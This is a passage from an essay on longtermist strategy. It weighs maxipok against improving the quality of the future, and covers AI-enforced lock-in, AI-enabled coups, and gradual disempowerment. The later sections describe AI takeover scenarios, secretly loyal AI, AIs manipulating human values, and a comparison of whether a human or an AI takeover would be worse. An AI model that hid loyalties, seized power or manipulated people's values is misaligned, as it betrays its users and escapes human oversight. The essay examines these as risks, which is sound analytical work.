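or about 30% of the possible value. If the first group had 31%, the future would be worth about 31%. With an 80% chance of survival, that extra one percentage point of resources would do as much good as raising the chance of survival to about 82.7%. The future can therefore take almost any value between zero and the maximum, and which value it takes depends on politics, persuasion and the rules for dividing space.

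Individuals could also divide their own resources, spending some on themselves, some on what is truly good and some on mistaken moral aims. One commenter in the forum discussion found it very likely that the best uses of resources are far better than most others. They still thought the value of the future would depend mainly on whether humanity had a thorough process of moral reflection, and on what percentage of resources people then used as it recommended. That percentage can vary continuously, even if the best use is far more valuable than the rest.

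Dividing resources among groups makes less difference if value has a low ceiling, because a group with a small share might produce enough good to reach it. But if other groups use their shares to create suffering, the total value again depends on how much those groups control.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best things are. If we give some weight to a theory on which futures fall into two clusters, and some to a theory on which they spread out evenly, we should give substantial probability to futures in the middle.

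Uncertainty about Dichotomy does not necessarily undermine maxipok because, as MacAskill and Assadi recognise, the theories may disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and the best future is worth 1,000 units on the theory that implies Dichotomy but only one unit on the other. Almost all the expected value then comes from the first theory, so someone who acted as though Dichotomy were certain would lose very little. Uncertainty is a problem for maxipok only if the stakes are comparable on the theories that reject Dichotomy.

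There is some reason to think that futures are either near-best or nearly worthless. It would be strange if the best future were better on a view where value has a ceiling than on a view where it doesn't. Objective moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, because people could know the truth and ignore it. It is still more tempting to think that people would converge on such truths, and that much more is at stake if they exist, than to think that a ceiling makes the best future better.

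Extremity of the Best is the hardest case, because some ways of comparing moral theories make the best future much better if it is true. But the same methods also favour ever more extreme views. If a view on which the best uses are 1,000 times better deserves extra weight for that reason, so does one on which they are 100,000 times better, or ten billion times better. Unless our confidence falls as fast as the numbers rise, each more extreme view outweighs the one before, and the expected value grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust those methods, though philosophers have no agreed replacement. Their objection about divided resources is the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on how moral theories are compared.

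### How many mistakes can a good future survive?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future can lose most of its value without any disaster, and without anybody noticing. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, often without recognising them as wrong. Many moral views imply that societies today also accept grave wrongs, though they differ on which ones. A defender of animals may point to factory farms, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality.

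Moorhouse and MacAskill list thirteen kinds of error that could be serious even in a rich and peaceful future. For several of them, every choice is unsafe on at least one reasonable view.

| What people have to decide | A choice they might make | How it could lose most of the value |
|---|---|---|
| How many people there should be | A small, very happy population around one star | If every happy life adds value, almost all of it is missing |
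| What rights digital minds should have | People own them like other software | The minds may live far worse than they could have, or owning them may be a grave wrong |
| What rights digital minds should have | They get full voting rights | They soon outnumber humans, and distinctively human values may disappear |
| What makes a life good | Beings that feel constant bliss and do little else | Friendship, knowledge and freedom may matter too |
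| Who should own distant stars | Everyone alive gets an equal share | Many owners may waste their shares or use them for harm |
| How varied lives should be | Endless copies of the single best life | Diversity may be an essential part of a good world |

These errors are especially damaging if the value of the future is a product of many factors, as Yudkowsky's claim about the fragility of values suggests. A society that scored 90% on each of thirteen such factors would achieve only about 25% of the possible value (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

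Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the idea by multiplying factors that are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of futures is worth 0.034, while one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48.

This partly restores Dichotomy. If we take 0.48 as the value of the best future we can reasonably hope for, about 81% of futures in the model have less than a tenth of that value, and only about 1.5% have more than half. Unless people deliberately aim at what is best, most surviving futures cluster near zero. Futures in which a civilisation did aim at it, and succeeded, might form a second cluster at the top.

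However, the model itself has no second cluster, only a thin tail that stretches from zero to the best future. Futures worth between 10% and 50% as much as the best one make up about 18% of the possibilities but contain about 56% of the expected value. Futures worth more than that contain only 16%.

Alongside human extinction, the cluster near zero would contain futures very unlike the ones that worry most people who follow maxipok, such as billions of years of peace and contentment in a society that had misunderstood wellbeing. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe can include that society, since it has permanently lost most of its potential. Maxipok would then recommend moral reflection and better institutions as ways of avoiding catastrophe, and much of the disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi would disappear. So a narrow target can preserve maxipok as a rule without justifying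 a focus on extinction and AI takeover.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, extends the product model to hundreds of factors and argues that the average future might then be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, which would make improving the future far more important than ensuring survival, even if improving it were extremely difficult. The figure depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well is also more likely to get population ethics right. If a hundred factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 1% of the best one, because the average of u¹⁰⁰ for u between 0 and 1 is 1/101. The post also objects that a model whose factors never fall below zero leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, and this criticism is harder to answer.

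A low fraction doesn't mean a bleak world, either, because the fractions measure a future's value relative to the best feasible one. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be better than our own world with all its pain removed.

### Could trade rescue most of the value?

If a great future is such a narrow target, people are unlikely to hit it by accident. MacAskill writes in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that people will need to try very hard to bring one about. But perhaps not everybody has to try, because a minority who know what is valuable could bargain with everyone else.

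Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth but can get most of the coins, because their owners prefer his money. People can make moral trades in the same way. Someone who cares about litter might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

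The possible gains from trade are much larger in space. Most people might be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians might want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. The majority could then keep our galaxy and the minority could take the others. The majority would get nearly everything it wants, and the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. On both views, the result would be close to the best possible future. Partly for this reason, Forethought considers trade the most likely route to a mostly great future.

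This bargain works because one side is easily satisfied. If two groups both wanted every galaxy, and each thought the other's use worthless, an equal split would give each side half of what it valued. Trade could then improve on conflict, but it would leave the future in the middle of the range, where almost no futures can fall if Dichotomy is true. A group might also gain by threatening to create what others hate most. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such threats could cancel the gains from trade or even reverse them.

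In *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then revised it to 5–10% after studying them more closely. These are personal judgments, but they show that a narrow target doesn't have to leave the average future's value close to zero.

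### The replies of 2026

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author in 2015, was the forum commenter who objected that a rule of thumb like maxipok can't be true or false. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he also complains that MacAskill and Assadi made their task too easy by choosing a very strong version of maxipok. He says this committed its defenders to a very strong version of Dichotomy, which he finds implausible and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted. That is fair to Bostrom, whose 2013 defence was more qualified, but anyone who follows maxipok almost without exception needs the strong version of Dichotomy.

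Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker Dichotomy that he finds much more intuitive. He thinks most lasting changes with predictable effects on the value of civilisation that take us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These changes would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. He accepts some exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

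Whether he is right depends on how likely the factors are to end up close to zero. In the product model, suppose that a treaty permanently fixes one factor, such as the treatment of digital minds, at a random value between 0 and 1, and that later generations would otherwise have brought it up to 1. The treaty eliminates more than 90% of the future's value only if the factor ends up below 0.1, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise the loss is serious but not catastrophic by his standard. For most lasting flaws to be catastrophic, the important factors would have to be closer to all or nothing. That is plausible for whether the minds that fill the universe are conscious at all, but much less plausible for the level of inequality or how well a constitution works.

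The commenter who had defended convergence also questioned the argument about divided resources, and thought that enough division would support Dichotomy. If ten groups have equal shares of the universe, and each has an independent 50% chance of using its share well, the fraction used well will usually be between 20% and 80%. With a million groups, it will almost always be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Nearly every surviving future would then have the same total value, and surviving until the division would matter most.

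The arithmetic is right, and a cluster at 50% would satisfy Dichotomy as well as one at 100%. But having many groups removes only the variation that comes from chance. Groups that all learned from the same AI advisers could still succeed or fail together. And if better education or fairer rules for allocating space raised each group's chance of using its share well from 50% to 51%, the future would be 2% better however many groups there were. The commenter expected the average to be hard to influence, but that depends on how much power people have over later generations, which can't be inferred from the number of groups.

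## Can anything short of catastrophe last?

Maxipok has a practical defence that works even if surviving futures vary greatly in value. Nobody can undo extinction, but people who survive can repair whatever else we get wrong, and they will probably know more than we do. Most of the effects of what we do now will also fade on their own. On this view, we should make sure there are later generations and leave improvements to them.

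One participant in the 2013 discussion of Beckstead's essay argued that changes to the English language, the American political system, the New York subway or Islam will almost certainly not matter in 5,000 years, just as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt don't matter to us. The participant asked for an example of a change that would be very harmful without being an existential catastrophe, that later people couldn't reverse even when reversing it would be a good idea, and that we could influence as predictably as we can influence extinction.

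Beckstead conceded that people with roughly the right values would repair most flaws, and that very specific standards would plausibly fade over time. But he thought values themselves might last, because the history of the major religions could easily have gone differently. A reply in the same thread suggested that without Pontius Pilate there might have been no Christianity, no Reformation and a different US Constitution.

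How much a change matters in the long run depends heavily on whether its effects fade. Suppose a reform makes life 10% better now, and the benefit halves every century. In total, it is worth about 14 years of life at today's level. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years at that level, cutting the risk of extinction by about 1.4 millionths of one percentage point would do as much good. But suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that the benefit never fades. That chance adds 0.01% to the expected value of the whole future, about 7,000 times as much as the fading benefit adds. So even if later people repair or forget nearly everything, the few changes that last could matter most.

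Extinction isn't certain to be a permanent loss either, because another species or aliens may take our place. If each has an independent 50% chance, there is only a 25% chance that our part of space would stay empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that if the replacements would be as good as us, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. Anyone who expects them to be worse is already judging how good distant civilisations would be, as is anyone who opposes an AI takeover for the sake of the far future. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think we can compare an AI's civilisation with ours but can't compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

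### How could AI hold a constitution in place?

History has been in constant flux, but it could still settle. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), look at what has brought down states: foreign enemies, the deaths of leaders, inventions that favour new values, and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove or weaken all of these causes.

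A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent would have to preserve its meaning, and a written text records only part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI that had studied the constitution and its purpose could answer such questions, and its makers could store exact copies of it around the world. Comparing the copies would correct random damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001%. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could then destroy the record.

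The AI must also want to enforce the constitution, which requires some success at alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving a fairly easy version of the alignment problem would be enough, because human-level AI would be capable enough to do the job and a power without rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check it. The three expect misaligned AI to rule the world if people fail to solve even this version, so ordinary politics would probably not continue then either.

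An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning could change its goals. So for difficult cases, the institution could restart the original AI and ask for its judgment. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The institution could give several restarted copies the evidence in different orders to check whether the order affects their judgment. Other copies could supervise the AIs that do routine work and reset them often.

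Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. It would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space independently. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten us. An asteroid or supervolcano is a global danger mainly because the dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, whereas AI systems could run on nuclear power.

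*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that, unless aliens intervene, a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years if it chose to. This conclusion is least certain where it depends on the AI's goals. The paper identifies no credible objection to complete stability, but it can't rule out every source of drift.

Lock-in of this kind doesn't require a world government. One country could lock in a constitution within its own borders, or two countries could have AIs enforce a treaty for ever, provided each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. The constitution needn't be tyrannical. It could protect basic rights, or guarantee only that people keep making decisions democratically, and leave everything else open to change.

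Values could also last without an enforcer. Past generations had limited control over what their successors believed, but people may be able to choose the preferences of the digital minds they create, and perhaps those of their children. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to watch them. Believers might edit their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith. Even well-meaning parents could end moral progress this way, if that progress depends on each generation forming its own views.

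### Would learning or chance undo it?

A commenter in the 2026 forum discussion of maxipok doubted that an AI's values would stay fixed as it kept learning, because its concepts might change. If its goal is to preserve democracy, for example, what that goal requires could change with the AI's idea of democracy, even if the wording stayed the same. Over a long enough time, AIs with supposedly fixed values might go through a vast range of different values.

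Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this danger and propose having less-informed copies check whether a more-informed copy has broken a rule that they never wanted broken. If the copies can't agree, the institution can avoid the question, and in the extreme case it can halt philosophical and technological progress. That might well work, but a civilisation that halted this progress to protect its values would probably lose most of its potential, so it would already count as an existential catastrophe under maxipok. Better examples of a lasting but moderate change would lock in only a few things, such as who votes or who owns what.

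Early differences can also have a lasting influence despite some drift. Suppose that, after a million years of change, a society that began as a democracy is still somewhat more likely to be humane than one that began as a dictatorship. The early difference then still affects the expected value of the future, even though the original constitution may have disappeared long ago.

The same commenter noted that even a rational AI dictator might sometimes act at random, and so eventually stumble out of lock-in. If an institution has a 1% chance of collapsing every century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. To last longer, it has to become safer as it ages. Let h(t) be the risk of collapse per year at age t. The chance of lasting until time T is

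S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

If h(t) falls fast enough for the total risk over all time to be finite, the institution has some chance of lasting for ever.

MacAskill describes how the risk could fall, and calls the result "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government who are secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40. If the terms keep doubling, 27 of them take the leaders past a billion years. With a 10% risk of losing power in every term, they have about a 6% chance of getting that far. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each term, the chance is about 81%, and further terms hardly reduce it.

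Leaders may therefore pass the point of no return before the means of permanent control exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who develops AGI during the second term and uses it to stay in power indefinitely. Longer life alone wouldn't be enough. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A dictator would also need protection from coups and foreign enemies, which loyal AI systems could provide.

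Chance could also destroy the whole civilisation. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, could spread through a galaxy, and that many independent settlements would eventually cause one. If a billion settled star systems each had a one in a trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, one would start every thousand years on average. Such disasters would shorten every lasting effect, including the benefit of surviving this century, so they give us no reason to put survival ahead of quality. JordanStone thinks that only an extremely widespread and effective system of governance could prevent them. A very long future might then depend on a permanent institution, and it would matter a great deal which one.

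### Would the first division of space be final?

The division of space could be permanent even without an AI to enforce it, if settled star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to move forces across many light-years, and the defender could probably see them coming. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a further argument that invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive. They can't count on finding equipment there to stop them, so they must carry fuel for braking, which the attacker also has to accelerate. If it takes nine tonnes of fuel to stop one tonne of ship, the attacker must accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one.

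The defender could also surround the system with dust. An invading spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light would cause a powerful explosion if it hit even a speck. The defender could also threaten to destroy everything of value in the system, which might remove the motive for invading.

Lasers avoid some of these problems, since they need no brakes and give the defender no warning. But as 80,000 Hours explains, someone firing from the Andromeda galaxy would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but habitats and fleets that make small random movements could by then be anywhere within an enormous volume.

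The defender's advantage is less clear if the attacker only wants to destroy, or if the most efficient structures are too large to dodge attacks. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. The division of space would be permanent only if defence stayed easier than attack until no important weapons were left to invent. In a note to his essay, MacAskill says he thinks star systems are more likely than not to favour the defender, but he isn't confident.

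If he is right, much depends on how people first divide up space. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins could keep nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. The decision could also come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could seize the resources of the solar system. With perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war.

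Even with permanent ownership of star systems, the owners' values could change. Owners could also trade systems or give them away, and ideas can spread to places that armies can't invade. MacAskill therefore doesn't count strong defences alone as lock-in. The first division of systems determines who gets to decide, but it affects the value of the distant future only if different owners, or their successors, would keep making different decisions.

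### How likely is lock-in this century?

MacAskill and Assadi write in *Beyond Existential Risk* that lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. They give no figure, so the strength of the claim depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. The claim is modest if the chance of extinction is 1%, but needs much more support if the chance is 15%.

In his own essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread, to fall by about a third this century. For example, if the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. If events before 2100 have a one in three chance of settling which it is, and otherwise leave the odds unchanged, the expected variance falls to about 1,667. He expects most of the reduction to come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

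His argument starts from forecasts of AGI on the site Metaculus, which at the time put its chance, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological progress, and that a small lead could then become a decisive one. Leaders facing new weapons and persuasive new ideologies would want to secure their power. If they could also live indefinitely, even purely selfish leaders would have a reason to make that power permanent.

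The chance of lock-in depends most on whether somebody would successfully use the means of permanent control if AGI brought them, and this is also the step with the least evidence behind it. Suppose that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 60% chance of bringing those means, which together makes 54%. If there is then a one in ten chance that somebody uses them successfully, the chance of lock-in is about 5%. If it is one in three, the chance of lock-in is 18%.

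MacAskill supports this claim with the long history of rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. These cases are good evidence that people with power try to entrench their views, but weaker evidence that they succeed. They also suggest that a regime can permanently destroy a rival belief even if its own beliefs don't last.

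People might also choose not to lock anything in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. But a committed democrat might think it reckless to leave a fascist takeover possible. The three authors also observe that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will end up in one eventually. That is a good reason to expect lock-in at some point, but not necessarily in our lifetimes.

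Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, chose lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but mostly about what is feasible. The comparison with extinction is therefore plausible if lock-in includes partial cases, such as a lasting division of space, but it is still largely guesswork for a single regime that controls the world forever.

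### Can anyone foresee which way an effect will go?

Even a permanent change is not a useful goal if nobody can tell whether it will be for the better. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the distant future. Pilate's part in the rise of Christianity may meet the first condition, and its effects have lasted 2,000 years so far, but nobody at the time could have used it to improve today's world.

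Let p be the chance that a change lasts, s the fraction by which it would then raise or lower the value of the future, and g the chance that it turns out to be an improvement. Ignoring its short-term effects, its expected benefit is

p × s × (2g − 1).

A reform might have a 1% chance of lasting and, if it lasts, change the future's value by 10% for better or worse. If it is as likely to do harm as good, its expected benefit is zero, however long the future is. If it has a 60% chance of being an improvement, its expected benefit is 0.02% of the future's value, which is as good as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points when survival is otherwise almost certain. A reform that is certain to help adds nothing to the distant future if it is also certain to fade.

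The 2013 objector asked which modern values anyone could have predicted from the writings of Peter Abelard, a leading theologian of the twelfth century. The challenge is fair, because 800 years of readers and rulers came between Abelard and us. Lock-in would make the forecast much shorter. Whoever writes an AI-enforced constitution would have to foresee how the AI would apply it, rather than how hundreds of later generations would reinterpret it. Someone who reforms schools today lacks this advantage, since decades of unpredictable politics may come before anything is locked in.

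Some directions are also easier to judge than others. MacAskill expects a permanent dictatorship to be worse than shared power, partly because people who seize absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and partly because a dictator never has to answer a moral argument. It is much harder to judge whether auctioning star systems would turn out better than dividing them equally. Postponing that decision requires less foresight, if the people who make it later are no worse than those who would make it now. The repair-later argument also supports postponement, because later people can easily repair only what we have left open to change.

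## What can go wrong if alignment succeeds?

Leaving big decisions to later generations helps only if those generations still hold power and can think clearly about how to use it, and solving alignment would guarantee neither. An AI is aligned, in the usual narrow sense, if it does what its makers or users intend, so the future it produces depends on who those people are and what they ask for. Obedient AI can also make a bad future easier to impose, because it will carry out orders that human soldiers and officials might refuse.

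### How could a few people seize power?

Every ruler so far has needed other people to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Bostrom's early lists included tyranny by whoever controlled the first superintelligence. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in much more detail how AI could remove a ruler's need for human help.

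Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to 90%. Copies of an AI model all have much the same dispositions, so they don't provide the protection that the other 990 people did. A million copies will probably all obey or all refuse.

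The report describes several ways to gain this kind of power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to her, and if those systems helped design later ones, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself, and act before anyone else had comparable systems.

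An AI army that openly obeys one leader counts as a success for alignment in the narrow sense. But a secretly loyal AI betrays most of the people who rely on it, so to them it is misaligned, whether its hidden goal came from an accident in training or from a saboteur.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. They also want auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several groups to share access to the most dangerous capabilities. But a system that decides for itself which orders are illegitimate is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. Developers could limit this problem by training systems to refuse only a short list of clear acts, such as firing on peaceful protesters, though a patient leader might be able to take control without ordering any of them.

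### Would a human takeover be better than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025) leans towards preferring a rogue machine to a human tyrant in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. The opposite preference is natural, because a human at least knows what happiness and friendship are.

Davidson begins by comparing ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from selfish acts that nobody notices. Developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and helpful, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He judged that the AI models of early 2025 were already nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

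But the people and AIs that seize power won't be typical of their kind. Suppose we score everyone's values on a scale where the average human gets 0 and the average AI gets 1. Human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. We know much less about the values of future AIs, so we give their curve a standard deviation of 3. If everyone below −1 seizes power, the humans who do so have an average score of about −1.5, and the AIs about −2.8. An AI takeover is therefore worse in this example, even though AIs have better values on average.

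Davidson doubts that selection works quite like this. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term aims are. An AI might want a flourishing world and think it is the best candidate to run it. Suppose the correlation between this respect and good aims is only 0.2, and the same fractions of humans and AIs seize power as before. The humans who seize power then score about −0.3 on average and the AIs about 0.2, so the AI takeover is now the better one. Nobody has measured this correlation, and the comparison depends heavily on it.

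Like MacAskill, Davidson worries that people who seize power are more likely to be sadistic, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to hurt anyone for its own sake. He also expects an AI to handle threats and other dangerous situations more competently than a human ruler, though a ruler who took AI advice could do equally well. On the other hand, many people behave badly only to get ahead, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to do so.

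His most important caveat is that he expected developers to train future systems increasingly on automated tasks, such as writing software, and reward them for finishing. This might teach an AI to make steady progress and use resources efficiently, but it wouldn't teach it much about what makes a world good. The caveat matters more now that the leading systems do much of their work as agents. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that various people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

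Alignment work can be worthwhile even if Davidson is right. Suppose it lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 5%, but raises the risk of a human takeover from 5% to 15% because obedient AI is useful to a would-be dictator. Suppose also that a future with no takeover is worth 100 units and a future under a misaligned AI is worth nothing. If the dictator's future is also worth nothing, the work adds 5 units, because the total risk of takeover falls from 25% to 20%. The work does harm only if the dictator's future is worse than −50, which would require enormous suffering.

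### Could people lose influence without a coup?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which humanity loses control without anyone seizing it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to keep them running. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

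In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did nearly all the work, every government could be in the same position as those funded by oil. AI police and soldiers would also make governments less afraid of a revolt.

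Competition could bring this about even if most people disliked it. A company that waits for human approval will lose business to one that lets AI decide at once, and governments face similar pressure from their rivals. Culture could change too. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities, but AI systems could go on spreading one that was fatal to humans.

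Some obvious remedies would solve one problem but create another. Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, which would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen even if each AI successfully follows its instructions, so aligning individual systems isn't enough to prevent it.

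People might not feel poorer as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose humans start with all the income, and their incomes grow by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, people are more than 11 times richer but receive only about 10% of total income. The rest goes to activities that serve no human purpose. In a harsher version, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The paper counts even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential.

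In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Their AI systems can invest for them, and if AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax these at more than 50%. The heads of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which aligned AI disempowers everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

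His argument about capital is strong but incomplete, because ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. Formal power also doesn't guarantee real power. British officials do a great deal in the name of the King, who has almost no say in it. If government AIs serve the institution, the ministers who nominally run it could end up like him. If the AIs serve the ministers personally, the result is closer to a dictatorship.

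A good deal depends on whether keeping people in charge delays economic growth once or slows it permanently. Imagine two countries whose economies double every year. If one pauses for a month to make sure its people will remain in control, its economy will always be about 6% smaller than the other's, which it can probably survive. But if keeping people in control permanently stretches its doubling time to 13 months, its economy will be only 7% as large as its rival's after 50 years. Critics of the paper tend to expect a one-time delay, while its defenders expect permanently slower growth.

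Davidson finds the story more plausible if AIs don't seek power but have some purposes of their own. He imagines about 20 leading companies selling AI systems that serve their users imperfectly. People get used to letting the systems spend some resources on worthless projects, and adopt beliefs that justify it. Those who object use less AI and lose their share of the economy. He doubts AIs would stay in this half-aligned state for long, because millions of them would be working on alignment. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be badly misaligned.

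Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. When people think a technology threatens them, they organise against it. Banks can fail because their customers expect them to, and Jedlička thinks the fear of advanced AI could likewise cause great upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance can also fail, or provoke a crackdown that concentrates power further.

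Davidson suggests leaving most work on this problem until signs of it appear, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. That is reasonable if people can still act by then. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. These measures are useful only if they reveal the problem while voters and governments still have enough influence to respond.

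### What if people ask for the wrong things?

Even if power stays widely shared and every AI serves its user faithfully, people may have mistaken values. In his December 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail in unfamiliar situations or on inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable.

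An aligned AI could unintentionally expose this weakness. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas can develop, or offer pleasures as hard to resist as an addictive game. It might also mislead them when they ask for moral advice. Suppose that one in a thousand arguments is a fallacy that we find more convincing than any sound argument. An AI that searches ten thousand arguments for the most convincing one will almost certainly choose a fallacy.

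Other AIs might deliberately try to change people's values. Dai thinks they would have an advantage over the AIs defending us, because it is much easier for a manipulator to check whether its target has changed their mind than for a defender to know whether the change was for the better.

In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, from the same month, Dai worried that AI would speed up some kinds of thinking much more than others. Engineers can test a new weapon, and mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a theory of ethics. Aligned AI could therefore give people far more power before they got much better at judging how to use it well.

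Obedient AI could also remove some of the pressures that have corrected moral mistakes in the past. Slaves rebelled and escaped, and some people who had worked in the slave trade testified against it. If slaveholders in 1750 had used machines perfectly aligned with their owners to guard plantations and crew ships, they would have had less to fear from rebellions, and fewer people could have testified about what they had seen.

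In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai considered several solutions, including solving the hard philosophical problems before building advanced AI, teaching AIs to do philosophy well, and postponing irreversible decisions until people had made more progress. He thought none looked easy, and postponement works only if rivals wait too.

AI advisers could help people reflect, but only those who want good advice. An AI that corrected the values of people who didn't want such advice would no longer be simply obedient, and its developers would have to decide which changes counted as corrections. There is little direct evidence of how serious the problem will be, because nobody has yet lived with AI advisers far more persuasive than any human.

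### Could nearly succeeding be worse than failing?

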